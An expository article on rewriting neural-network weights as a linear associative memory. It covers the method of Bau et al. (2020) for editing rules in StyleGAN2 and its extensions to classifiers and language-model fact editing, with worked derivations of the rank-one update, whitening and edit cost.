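# Rewriting a neural network's weights as an associative memory: the method of Bau et al. (2020) and its successors

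## Image generators, and matrices that store associations

Model rewriting is the task of changing a rule inside a trained neural network by editing its weights, without retraining it. A rule is a regularity across many outputs, such as "tower tops are pointed" or "horses have bare heads". Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, set out the task and a method for doing it in image generators. The method treats one layer of the network as a memory made from a matrix, a kind of memory that dates from 1972. Other researchers have since adapted the method to image classifiers, language models and text-to-image systems.

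One of the 2020 edits put hats on horses. It used a version of StyleGAN2, NVIDIA's image generator, trained on about two million photographs of horses. A user selected a rider's hat in one generated picture, pasted it onto a horse's head in another, and marked four more horse heads to show where the change should apply. The program then computed a small change to the weights of a single layer. After that, the generator produced horses wearing hats in many poses and settings, without anyone editing the pictures by hand. Bau and colleagues report that the training photographs include no horses in hats and that the original generator never produces one. Anyone can easily check the claim about the generator by drawing samples from it, and it means that the edit did more than make a rare kind of picture common.

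This edit changes every picture the model generates afterward, whereas a photo editor changes one picture at a time. In a blog post also titled *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau (2020) compared using his earlier picture-editing tool to changing a field in a database record, and rewriting a model to changing the program's logic.

On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues give two reasons for rewriting a network's weights. They want to understand how a network organises what it learned in training, and they want people to be able to make models for which no data set exists. Another of their edits, for example, produced a generator of churches with trees growing out of their towers, though no collection of such photographs exists. In an interview for MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* (2020), Bau complained that these generators only learn patterns already present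 in their data. An edit might produce the model a user wants without helping anyone understand the network, since it can work even if the theory behind it is wrong.

### From a random code to a picture

StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). A GAN is trained using two networks. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given picture came from the training data. Training alternates between making the discriminator better at telling real pictures from generated ones and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. After training, the generator can produce pictures without the discriminator.

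*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) described the original StyleGAN. A small network converts a random code of 512 numbers into a second list of 512 numbers, which sets the "styles" that steer each later layer. The generator builds every image from the same 4×4 grid, which has 512 numbers at each position. Two layers work at that size, two more at 8×8, and so on, doubling up to 1024×1024, where a last step turns the result into colours.

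Different layers control different features of the image. Karras, Laine and Aila showed this by generating faces that took their styles from one face in some layers and from another face in the rest. The layers at 4×4 and 8×8 resolution controlled pose, face shape and eyeglasses. Those at 16×16 and 32×32 controlled smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the finest layers mostly controlled colour and texture.

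The block of numbers that passes from one layer to the next is called a feature map. Each of the map's 512 channels is a grid, like a greyscale picture, that shows where that channel is active. Rewriting works with feature vectors, each of which contains the values of all 512 channels at one position and describes what is there, such as a horse's ear or a patch of sky.

A convolutional layer computes each new feature vector as a weighted sum of the old ones in a small neighbourhood, using the same weights at every position. Training fixes the weights, and afterwards only the random code varies from picture to picture. In StyleGAN2, introduced in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), the style also rescales the weights for each picture, multiplying every weight applied to input channel $i$ by a number $s_i$. All pictures still share the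 same stored weights, so changing a stored weight changes the generator itself, not just one picture.

The obvious way to add a rule is to train a bit more. Alter a few generated pictures by hand, then adjust all the weights $\theta$ until the generator returns the altered pictures for those codes, with a penalty for changing anything else. Bau and colleagues write this as

$$\theta_1 = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{constraint}}(\theta),$$

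where the first term measures how far pictures in general drift from what the old generator produced, the second measures how far the examples are from their targets, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The trouble is that StyleGAN2 has 30 million adjustable numbers and the user has supplied a handful of pictures. An enormous number of weight settings will reproduce those pictures, and few of them will also put a hat on the next horse. In practice the generator quickly overfitted: it matched the look of the examples without acquiring a general rule.

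Small data sets cause a related problem in ordinary GAN training. *Few-shot Image Generation via Masked Discrimination* (Zhu, 2022) describes how, with around ten images, the discriminator can memorise them all and push the generator into copying them, so that variety collapses. The fine-tuning that Bau and colleagues describe has no discriminator, but too many free weights are enough to cause the problem there.

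### Switching single units off

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) had earlier taken a different approach in *GAN Dissection*, examining single channels of the generator, which they call units, to see whether any corresponded to objects.

They first had a separate network label the pixels of generated pictures as tree, sofa, door and so on. Then they enlarged each unit's grid to the size of the picture, kept the area where the unit's value exceeded a threshold, and compared that area with the labelled object. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit scored 0.34 for tables. Its area matched the tables' pixels only loosely, but it did so across tables of different colours, shapes and viewpoints. In that layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

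A unit can be active where tables appear without helping to produce them. So the next step was to force a set of units to zero, or to a fixed high value, and count how many pixels of the object disappeared or appeared. Zeroing 20 units in a generator of conference rooms removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but only shrank the tables and chairs. Bau and colleagues guessed that the training data contained no conference rooms without chairs.

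They also used the technique for repairs. Picking out 20 units associated with visible defects took about ten minutes. Zeroing those units cut the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the gap between generated and real pictures, from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. These scores come from pictures chosen because the faulty units were strongly active in them, so they describe the generator's bad output and are weak evidence about its average output.

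Forcing the door units on at a spot on a building produced a door there, with a size, orientation and style that suited the building. Doing the same in the sky or on a tree produced no door, because later layers cancelled the change based on the context. Bau told MIT News that this looked to him like an "if" statement in a program, and that he then searched the layers for where such conditions were stored.

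Zeroing a unit alters every picture, so it is a crude way of editing a model. But it can only increase or reduce something the generator already produces, and later layers may undo the change. Putting hats on horses requires a link the generator lacks, from "top of a horse's head" to "hat". To store such links, Bau and his co-authors drew on research from before the era of deep networks.

### A matrix as a memory

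James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen arrived at the idea independently. In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, Anderson (1972) considered one group of neurons in the brain that sends connections to another. He assumed that learning changes each connection in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. If two patterns of activity have occurred together, presenting the first again brings back the second, plus an amount of noise that he could calculate. He called the memory "interactive" because all the stored patterns share the same connections and interfere with one another slightly. For the simpler task of recognising whether a pattern has occurred before, the signal-to-noise ratio is $MN/K$, where $N$ is the number of neurons in each group, $M$ is the number of connections arriving at each receiving neuron and $K$ is the number of stored pairs.

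Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* (1972) put the same construction into matrix algebra. In Bau and colleagues' terms, a memory stores pairs of column vectors, each made of a key $k$ and a value $v$. The matrix for a pair is $vk^T$, whose entry in row $i$, column $j$ is $v_i k_j$, Anderson's product of the activities at the two ends of a connection. The memory stores many pairs as the sum of their matrices, and multiplying that sum by a key recalls the corresponding value.

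Two pairs are enough to see why this works. Let $W = v_1k_1^T + v_2k_2^T$, and suppose that the keys have length one and are orthogonal, meaning that $k_1^Tk_2 = 0$. Then

$$Wk_1 = v_1(k_1^Tk_1) + v_2(k_2^Tk_1) = v_1\cdot 1 + v_2\cdot 0 = v_1.$$

The second pair contributes nothing to the result, although it is stored in the same matrix entries as the first. Multiplying by $k_2$ returns $v_2$ in the same way. If each key has $N$ numbers, the matrix can store up to $N$ such pairs, because at most $N$ vectors of that size can be orthogonal to one another.

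No single matrix entry holds a memory, and the scheme tolerates a good deal of damage. In a computer simulation, Kohonen stored two 140-point patterns using 4,000 randomly placed connections, about a fifth of the possible number. When he presented a fragment of either pattern, he recovered most of the full pattern. Real neurons and the layers of a generator are only roughly linear. Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö (1981) noted in *Storage and Processing of Information in Distributed Associative Memory Systems* that linearity was meant only as a first approximation.

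Orthogonality is a strict requirement, though, since the feature vector for a brown horse's head surely resembles the one for a grey horse's head. For example, the keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ both have length one but overlap, since $k_1^Tk_2 = 0.6$. If the same sum stores the values $v_1 = (10, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 10)$ under these keys, then $Wk_1 = v_1 + 0.6\,v_2 = (10, 6)$ instead of $(10, 0)$. Kohonen called this contamination crosstalk.

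His later remedy, which Bau and colleagues took over, was to stop building the matrix by simple addition and to choose the $W$ that makes the total squared error $\sum_i \lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2$ as small as possible. This is ordinary least squares, the calculation behind fitting a line to a scatter of points. At the minimum, the leftover errors, each multiplied by its own key, must cancel out: $\sum_i (v_i - Wk_i)k_i^T = 0$. Write all the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and all the values as the columns of $V$, and the condition becomes the normal equation:

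$$WKK^T = VK^T.$$

The right-hand side is the 1972 memory, the sum of each value times its key's transpose. On the left, $KK^T$ is the sum of each key times its own transpose. This second-moment matrix, $C$, measures how strongly each pair of channels tends to be active together across all the keys, and the formula for Bau's weight change depends on it. Multiplying the least-squares memory by $C$ therefore gives the 1972 memory.

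If $C$ has an inverse, the equation rearranges to $W = VK^TC^{-1}$, and recall becomes $Wk = VK^T(C^{-1}k)$. This is the same as adjusting the key by $C^{-1}$ and then looking it up in the old memory. For the two overlapping keys above, $k_1$ becomes $C^{-1}k_1 = (1, -0.75)$. Its product with $k_1$ is 1 and its product with $k_2$ is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, so the adjusted key no longer picks up the other value, and recall gives $(10, 0)$ again.

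The fix is exact as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others, which limits the number of keys to $N$. A generator exceeds that limit with a single image, whose 32×32 feature map supplies 1,024 keys of 512 numbers each, and every further image adds another 1,024. With that many keys, least squares can only minimize the total error. Every occurrence of a key counts toward that total, so the recalled values will tend to be most accurate for the most common kinds of key.

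## How a convolutional layer can be read as a memory

Kohonen's memory is a matrix that multiplies one key at a time. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, usually described as acting on whole neighbourhoods of the feature map. Bau and colleagues reshape this array into a matrix so that the layer can be read as a memory like Kohonen's.

In their example, a layer takes in 512 channels, puts out 256 and uses a 3×3 neighbourhood. That makes 256 × 512 × 3 × 3 weights, or about 1.2 million. They amount to nine matrices of size 256×512, one for each step $\delta$ from an input position to an output position (one up and one left, one up, and so on, including staying put). If $k(q)$ is the feature vector at input position $q$, the output at position $p$ is

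$$y(p) = \sum_{\delta} W_\delta\, k(p-\delta).$$

Each output position sums contributions from nine input positions, but we can also group these contributions by input position. The layer multiplies the vector $k(q)$ at input position $q$ by all nine matrices. Stacking those matrices vertically gives a single matrix $W$ with 256 × 9 = 2,304 rows and 512 columns. The product $v = Wk(q)$ then contains 2,304 numbers, which form a 3×3 patch with 256 channels at each position. The layer adds this patch to the output, centred on $q$, and does the same for every other input position, summing the patches where they overlap.

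A one-dimensional layer with a single channel illustrates this. Suppose its weights send 1 times the input to the left neighbour, 3 times the input to the same position and 2 times the input to the right neighbour, and the input is 4, 0, 10. The 4 produces the patch (4, 12, 8) and the 10 produces (10, 30, 20). The middle position receives 8 from the first patch and 10 from the second, which add up to 18. Gathering gives the same result, 2×4 + 3×0 + 1×10 = 18.

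A key is the 512-number feature vector at one location, and its value is the 3×3 patch that the layer adds around that location. Reshaping the weights this way doesn't change the computation, so it is no evidence that the layer "really is" a memory. The same weights can just as well form a 256×4,608 matrix, whose keys are entire 3×3 neighbourhoods and whose values are single feature vectors. Whether single locations make sensible keys depends on what the features came to represent during training, which we can only learn by inspecting them.

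### What a key matches and what a value draws

Bau and colleagues examined keys and values in a StyleGAN2 model that generates images of churches. For keys, they took one feature vector and searched other generated images for locations with a closely matching vector. The matches fell on similar kinds of places in different images. For values, they kept the features at one location, set the features everywhere else to zero and ran the remaining layers. The generator still drew a recognisable arrangement of shapes in that small region.

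Both demonstrations are illustrations, with a handful of examples and no count of how often a key matches the wrong place. They also concern different parts of the network. The first is about the earlier layers, which compute the keys and give similar places similar vectors. Rewriting needs this similarity, because otherwise a change made for one tower top would miss the next one. But the similarity would hold even if the layer being edited had random weights. The second demonstration involves that layer's output, though the picture also depends on every layer after it.

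A key is a pattern across all 512 channels, so single channels don't have to mean anything. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) found that single units in an image classifier match more recognisable concepts than the axes of an arbitrarily rotated version of the same layer do. The memory doesn't depend on how concepts line up with units, because if we rotate all the keys and apply the opposite rotation to the matrix, every key still returns the same value.

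### The optimality hypothesis

On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues hypothesize that a generator's weights act as an "Optimal Linear Associative Memory", which is Kohonen's least-squares version. In the slides for a talk, *Rewriting Generative Networks*, Bau (2020) states this as an assumption that a layer's purpose is to recall values from keys with as little error as possible. The hypothesis means that there are pairs $(k_i, v_i)$ for which the trained weights $W_0$ are the least-squares solution and so satisfy the normal equation, $W_0KK^T = VK^T$.

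The trained weights behave as if someone had chosen a list of keys and values and solved for the matrix that best maps each key to its value. Bau's thesis compares such a layer to a lookup table in which one entry maps "top of a tower" to "draw a pointy rooftop".

If this is right, each rule has its own line in the space of possible weights. The direction of that line depends on the key and the overall statistics of the keys, but not on the value. An editor could therefore find where to make a change without knowing what the rule currently produces.

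Nobody has the list of key-value pairs. Training does not specify which value a layer should return for each key. It adjusts all the generator's weights together so that the discriminator classifies the finished images as real. Without a list from another source, any matrix meets the least-squares condition. If each $v_i$ is defined as the matrix's output for $k_i$, the total error is zero, so even a random matrix is a least-squares optimum for those pairs.

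Bau and colleagues' derivation of the weight change holds whether or not training ever solved a memory problem. It assumes only that $V$ satisfies the normal equation, and the layer's current outputs, $V = W_0K$, satisfy it. With this choice of $V$, keeping the error on the old pairs small means keeping the layer's outputs close to what they are now, which anyone editing a model wants anyway.

The method also requires that the second-moment matrix $C = KK^T$ have an inverse and come from keys like those the generator will produce later. In practice, Bau's thesis explains, one estimates $C$ by averaging $kk^T$ over a sample of generated features. If no sampled key has a component in some direction of the 512-dimensional space, $C$ has no inverse. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, argue that when a new key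 has a component in such a direction, the edit disturbs the old pairs. This seems wrong for the sampled keys, since a weight change confined to that direction has no effect on them, but the edit could disturb pairs whose keys the sample missed.

The least-squares error treats each patch separately, but the patches overlap, so later layers receive the sum of nine contributions at each position. Small errors in those contributions can cancel or add up. If all nine errors are the same, the squared error of the sum is nine times the total of the separate squared errors. Neighbouring feature vectors often resemble each other, so the errors are likely to add up to some extent. The derivation also leaves out the nonlinear function that a real layer applies after the matrix multiplication.

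Bau and colleagues tested whether patches work without their neighbours, and whether changing the weights in the predicted direction changes one rule without affecting others. These experiments bear on the second half of the hypothesis, about what happens when someone changes the weights. The first half, about how training leaves the weights, remains an assumption because Bau and colleagues didn't compare trained weights with the least-squares solution for independently obtained pairs.

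There is an exact result about what training leaves in a linear layer, and it describes a different memory. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, took it from work of the 1960s. Each step of gradient descent changes a layer's matrix by the product of an error signal $e_t$, which says how the output should have moved, and the input $x_t$ at that step. After $T$ training inputs, the weights are

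$$W = W_{\text{init}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t x_t^T.$$

This has the form of the 1972 memory, added to the random starting weights. The keys are all the inputs seen during training. The values are corrections rather than patterns to draw, so an input that the layer already handled perfectly contributes nothing. The result holds for plain gradient descent, but not for optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam.

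Irie and colleagues also point out that the same matrix can be split into other sets of pairs. A layer therefore always "stores pairs", but this tells us very little until something else determines which pairs. The best weights also depend on the training objective. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied a matrix that only has to score the right output above the others, and found that the best weights, unlike the simple sum, raise the right score just above the other scores.

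### Testing a layer with isolated patches

Bau and colleagues write that a convolution can be seen either as combining information from neighbouring locations to produce edges, textures and shapes, or as a memory that holds many separate associations, one for each kind of location. The memory view suits a layer only if the features at one location mean much the same thing whatever surrounds them.

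To find layers whose features don't depend heavily on their neighbours, Bau et al. cut many patches out of a layer's feature map, rendered each one on its own, and compared the results with crops of the same size from the generator's ordinary pictures. If the features do depend heavily on their neighbours, the isolated patches should look wrong.

They measured the difference by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This runs both sets of pictures through Inception, a trained image classifier, and records a feature vector for each picture. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ as the average vectors of the two sets, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ as their covariance matrices, the distance is

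$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Two sets with the same average and covariance score zero. A low score here means that cutting away the neighbours made little difference.

By this measure, the most suitable layers were 6 to 11 in StyleGAN2, and 4 and above in Progressive GAN, NVIDIA's predecessor to StyleGAN. These numbers refer to feature maps, not convolutions. StyleGAN2's first feature map is the fixed starting grid, so its 7th convolution turns map 7 into map 8. Bau and colleagues edited that convolution in the church model and the 9th in the face model, and the input and output maps of both fall within the recommended range. In Progressive GAN, the map and convolution numbers match.

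This test can't show whether a patch produces the same object by itself as it does in the full picture, because FID compares whole sets of pictures and the ordinary crops were random. If a patch produced a door in its usual surroundings but a convincing window by itself, the score would not get worse. Bau et al. say that the object usually stays the same, but their evidence for this is a set of side-by-side pictures of churches and kitchens.

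A layer can also pass the test and still be useless for a particular edit. StyleGAN's finest layers mostly control colour and texture, so even if their features were perfectly independent of one another, there would be no key for "top of a horse's head". A suitable layer has to be late enough that neighbouring locations matter little, but early enough that a single location represents part of an object.

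The test also doesn't take the intended edit into account. For an edit that reversed how window light reflects off kitchen tables, Bau and colleagues tried every layer of a Progressive GAN and chose layer 6, where a rank-one change came closest to the target. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, also chose layers by trial when they applied the method to image classifiers, keeping whichever did best on a set of validation images. They had first tried earlier layers, which gave worse results. Yang and colleagues edited different layers of a ResNet-18 classifier and found that the effect varied a good deal, with no layer best for every case. They now estimate the best layer separately for each fault they want to correct. These results don't contradict the patch test, because classifiers don't generate images, but they are a reason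 not to treat any range of layers as a general rule.

### Where the reading should fail

The mismatch between keys and parts of objects is clearest in the coarsest layers. On a 4×4 grid, each location covers a sixteenth of the image. A tower may spread over several locations and share each of them with sky and trees, so no single key represents the top of the tower.

The layers after the edited one can also make an edit fail. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tried to add doors to the sky, but later layers cancelled them. Adding doors worked especially well where there was already a window or brickwork. What appears at a location therefore doesn't depend only on the value there. Bau's slides give a similar example for rewriting, where the key is a patch of sky over a rooftop and the new value is a door, and they label it a difficult case. Even if an edit stores that value exactly, later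 layers may keep the door from appearing.

A key belongs to one location, but it can contain information about distant parts of the picture because the earlier layers have already mixed it in. In the kitchen model, the feature vector for a patch of tabletop can include information about a window across the room, which is presumably why a change to one layer could reverse the reflections. If the earlier layers haven't brought that information to the tabletop, the edited layer has no key that distinguishes a table near a window from any other table.

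Some networks, such as ResNet classifiers, also have skip connections, which carry a copy of a block's input around the block's layers and add it to the block's output. Santurkar and colleagues note that this can weaken or cancel an edit made inside the block. They therefore edited only the last convolution before the addition and treated the copy as part of that layer's output. The value they store is then the sum of the convolution's output and the copy, so the edited weights have to compensate for the copy's contribution.

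## Deriving the weight change: constrained least squares and whitening

To put hats on horses, the edited weights must return a new value $v_*$ (the features of a hat) for a chosen key $k_*$ (the top of a horse's head). A great many matrices do this. In the layer described above, the requirement amounts to 2,304 equations, one for each number in the value, and the matrix has about 1.2 million entries. Bau and colleagues choose the matrix that leaves the smallest error on the pairs already in the memory:

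$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \lVert V - WK\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wk_* = v_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries. This is Kohonen's least-squares problem with a hard constraint added. The new value has to come out exactly, whatever that costs the old ones.

### From the constraint to a rank-one change

The textbook method for such problems uses Lagrange multipliers, one for each equation in the constraint. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write out the steps, since they use the same update to change facts in language models. Collect the multipliers in a column vector $\Lambda$ and form

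$$L(W,\Lambda) = \tfrac12\lVert WK - V\rVert^2 - \Lambda^T(Wk_* - v_*).$$

At the solution, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero, which gives

$$W_1KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T.$$

Without the last term this would be the normal equation, which the original weights satisfy: $W_0KK^T = VK^T$. Subtracting one from the other removes $V$ altogether and leaves $(W_1 - W_0)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$, with $C = KK^T$ as before. Multiply both sides on the right by $C^{-1}$, which is symmetric because $C$ is, and the result is

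$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

The vector $d = C^{-1}k_*$ is the update direction. The weight change $\Lambda d^T$ is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and each of its rows is a multiple of $d^T$.

The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$. Applying both sides to $k_*$ gives $v_* = W_0k_* + \Lambda\,(k_*^TC^{-1}k_*)$, and the quantity in brackets is a single positive number, so

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}.$$

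The numerator is the residual $r$, the difference between the value the user wants and the value the layer currently returns. Because the squared error is convex, this solution is the minimum. Bau and colleagues leave $\Lambda$ as the solution of a linear system, while Meng and colleagues give the explicit fraction.

The direction $d$ doesn't depend on the new value. Each row of $W$ produces one entry of the value, and the squared error is a sum over the rows, so the change to each row can be solved for separately. Row $i$ has to shift its output for $k_*$ by $r_i$ while shifting its outputs for the other keys as little as possible. The keys are the same for every row, so these problems differ only in $r_i$. Doubling $r_i$ doubles the best change without changing its direction, so the change to every row is a multiple of $d$.

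An editor can therefore compute $C$ once for a layer and reuse it for every edit. $C$ can be either a sum or an average over the keys, because its scale doesn't affect the weight change. For example, doubling $C$ halves $d$ and doubles $\Lambda$, and these effects cancel.

The target values $V$ dropped out of the answer, and there is a simple way to see why. Write $\Delta$ for the weight change $W_1 - W_0$. The normal equation makes the leftover errors cancel when multiplied by their keys, $(V - W_0K)K^T = 0$, so the cross term disappears when we expand the square:

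$$\lVert V - (W_0+\Delta)K\rVert^2 = \lVert V - W_0K\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is the error before the edit. The second is the total squared change in the layer's outputs over the stored keys, and it is the only term that depends on the edit. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) starts from the second term alone and derives the same formula.

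The two starting points would give different weight changes if someone had a list of correct values and the trained weights were not the best fit to it. The constrained minimum would then also correct old errors, and in general the change would no longer have rank one.

### A memory with three keys

For example, suppose a memory has weights $W_0 = (1,0)$, stores the keys $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, and returns a single number for each key. Its outputs are 1, 1 and 0. We want to change the output for $(1,0)$ from 1 to 3.

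Adding up $kk^T$ over the three keys gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The update direction is the first column of $C^{-1}$, $d = (2/3, -1/3)$. Its dot product with $k_*$ is $2/3$ and the residual is 2, so $\Lambda = 2 / (2/3) = 3$. The weights change by $3d = (2,-1)$ and become $(3,-1)$.

An editor who ignored $C$ would add a multiple of the key itself, which gives $(3,0)$. This also stores the new value exactly, but the outputs for the other keys differ:

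| Key | Output before | After the edit with $C^{-1}$ | After the edit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, edited | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Squared damage to the other two | | 2 | 4 |

The lowest possible damage is 2. Any weights that return 3 for $(1,0)$ have the form $(3,b)$, and their damage is $(2+b)^2 + b^2$, which is smallest at $b=-1$.

The better edit changes the weights more than the cruder one does, since $(2,-1)$ has squared length 5 and $(2,0)$ has squared length 4. Keeping the weights close to their old values is therefore a different goal from keeping the outputs close to theirs. The better edit also changes the output at $(0,1)$, which the cruder one leaves alone, but it changes the output at $(1,1)$ less, and least squares minimizes only the total squared change.

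Softening the constraint would make the weight change smaller but keep its direction. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) stores many facts at once by adding the new pairs to the list of old ones and minimising the combined error. For a single new pair with the same weight as each old one, the change is $r\,d^T/(1 + k_*^TC^{-1}k_*)$. In the example, the output for $(1,0)$ would rise to 1.8 instead of 3, because the error still includes the old pair, whose value is 1.

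### What the inverse does to a key

The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions in the space of keys. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the sum of the stored keys' squared components along direction $j$, so it is large for directions that many keys share. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ divides its component along each direction $j$ by $\lambda_j$.

In the three-key memory, the direction $(1,1)$ has eigenvalue 3 and $(1,-1)$ has eigenvalue 1. The key $(1,0)$ is the sum of $\frac{1}{2}(1,1)$ and $\frac{1}{2}(1,-1)$. Dividing each part by its eigenvalue gives $\frac{1}{6}(1,1)+\frac{1}{2}(1,-1)=(2/3,-1/3)$. The division shrinks the component that the keys share relative to the one that distinguishes them. In a generator of horses, a component that is strong wherever there is daylight would contribute little to $d$, even if it were one of the largest components of $k_*$, and one that occurs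 mainly at the ears would contribute more.

Whitening is half of this operation. The matrix $C^{-1/2}$ divides each component by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ instead of $\lambda_j$, so applying it twice is the same as applying $C^{-1}$. The second-moment matrix of the rescaled keys $k' = C^{-1/2}k$ is

$$C^{-1/2}\,C\,C^{-1/2} = I,$$

the identity matrix: no two channels tend to be active together any more, and every direction has equal strength. To keep the outputs the same, we rescale the weights the opposite way, $W' = WC^{1/2}$, so that $W'k' = Wk$.

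In these coordinates the editing problem becomes almost trivial. The total squared change in the outputs, $\lVert\Delta K\rVert^2$, equals $\lVert\Delta'\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The two goals that came apart in the example are now the same goal. The smallest weight change that sends the whitened key $k_*'$ to the new value is

$$\Delta' = \frac{r\,k_*'^T}{k_*'^Tk_*'}.$$

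This is Anderson's 1972 product of an output pattern and a key, divided by the key's squared length. Converting back to the original coordinates multiplies it by $C^{-1/2}$ once more and gives the formula derived above. Bau and colleagues' edit therefore applies Anderson's rule to whitened keys, while the crude edit in the example applies it to the original keys, which overlap.

### How far the other outputs move

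The formula also gives the effect on any other input $k$, whether or not it was among the stored keys:

$$\Delta k = r\;\frac{k_*^TC^{-1}k}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}.$$

Every output moves along the direction of the residual $r$, and the fraction sets how far. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao et al., 2024) calls this fraction $p$ and defines it as the dot product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key. If an input has $p = 1$, its output moves as far as the edited key's output. If $p = 0$, its output does not move, and if $p$ is negative, its output moves the opposite way. In the three-key memory, $p$ is $1/2$ for $(1,1)$ and $-1/2$ for $(0,1)$, which accounts for the changes of 1 and −1.

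$p$ measures similarity but divides only by the edited key's length, so unlike a cosine, it can exceed 1 when an input's whitened key is longer than the edited key's. It is also asymmetric, so an edit to one key can disturb a second key more than the same edit to the second would disturb the first.

The same fraction determines whether an edit generalises. A second horse's head gets a hat to the extent that its whitened key overlaps with the edited one, while a patch of fence changes little if its overlap is small. Wanted generalisation and interference both come from this overlap, so hats could also appear on cows if their whitened keys overlapped enough with the edited one, even if the user didn't intend it.

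Hu and colleagues calculated $p$ for every pair among 128 subjects, such as people and products, in 11 language models. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that were not. In the first layer of four models, $p$ exceeded 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. In GPT-J, one of the four, it rounded to 1.00, as did $p$ for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". An edit to that layer of GPT-J that made French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's.

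Hu and colleagues conclude that such pairs are closely related pieces of knowledge. It seems at least as likely that their feature vectors are similar because the names in each pair end in the same characters, and a model's first layer has incorporated little information from the rest of the name. Whitened similarity compares feature vectors, which may not reflect what the inputs mean to a person.

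Hu and colleagues also measured angles between keys in two of the models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Most whitened keys were nearly perpendicular to each other, unlike the original activations. They take this as a sign that models tend to store facts in separate directions. But whitening by construction spreads keys evenly over all directions, which alone would make most pairs nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The result is better evidence that whitening reduces typical interference than that training stored the facts in separate directions.

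### Which keys are cheap to edit

Putting the solution back into the quantity it minimises gives the price of an edit. The total squared change over the stored keys is

$$\lVert\Delta K\rVert^2 = \lVert\Lambda\rVert^2\, d^TCd = \lVert\Lambda\rVert^2\, k_*^TC^{-1}k_* = \frac{\lVert v_* - W_0k_*\rVert^2}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}.$$

No other way of storing the new value exactly can have a lower total. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, prove the same result using an average over keys, and call the denominator the key's leverage, a term from statistics. Leverage equals the sum of $k_j^2/\lambda_j$ over the eigenvectors, where $k_j$ is the component of $k_*$ along direction $j$. A key has high leverage if much of it lies in directions that the other keys seldom use, and the higher the leverage, the lower the total for a given change in output. Doubling a key's length quadruples its leverage,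 because a smaller weight change then produces the same shift in output.

For the three-key memory, the formula gives $4/(2/3) = 6$. Because $(1,0)$ is itself a stored key, this total includes its intended change of 4, and the remaining 2 is the damage to the other keys. For a key that occurs once in the list and has leverage $h$, the damage to the other keys is $\lVert r\rVert^2(1/h - 1)$.

If $C$ is an average over the keys, the mean leverage of the keys equals the number of channels, because the mean of $k^TC^{-1}k$ is the trace of $C^{-1}C$. In a layer with 512 channels, editing a key of average leverage therefore produces a mean squared change of $\lVert r\rVert^2/512$, so the root-mean-square change is about 4% of the intended one. For a much more common kind of key, with a leverage of 50, it would be about 14%.

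A large increase in the total error isn't necessarily a bad sign, though. Suppose someone changes what a church generator draws for plain blue sky. The error rises sharply because many locations have nearly the same key and change too, which is presumably what the user wanted. The total includes those changes in the same way as damage to a roof. An edit to a very unusual key adds little error, partly because hardly anything else changes with it. If a rule should apply widely, the example that adds the least error when edited may therefore be a poor choice.

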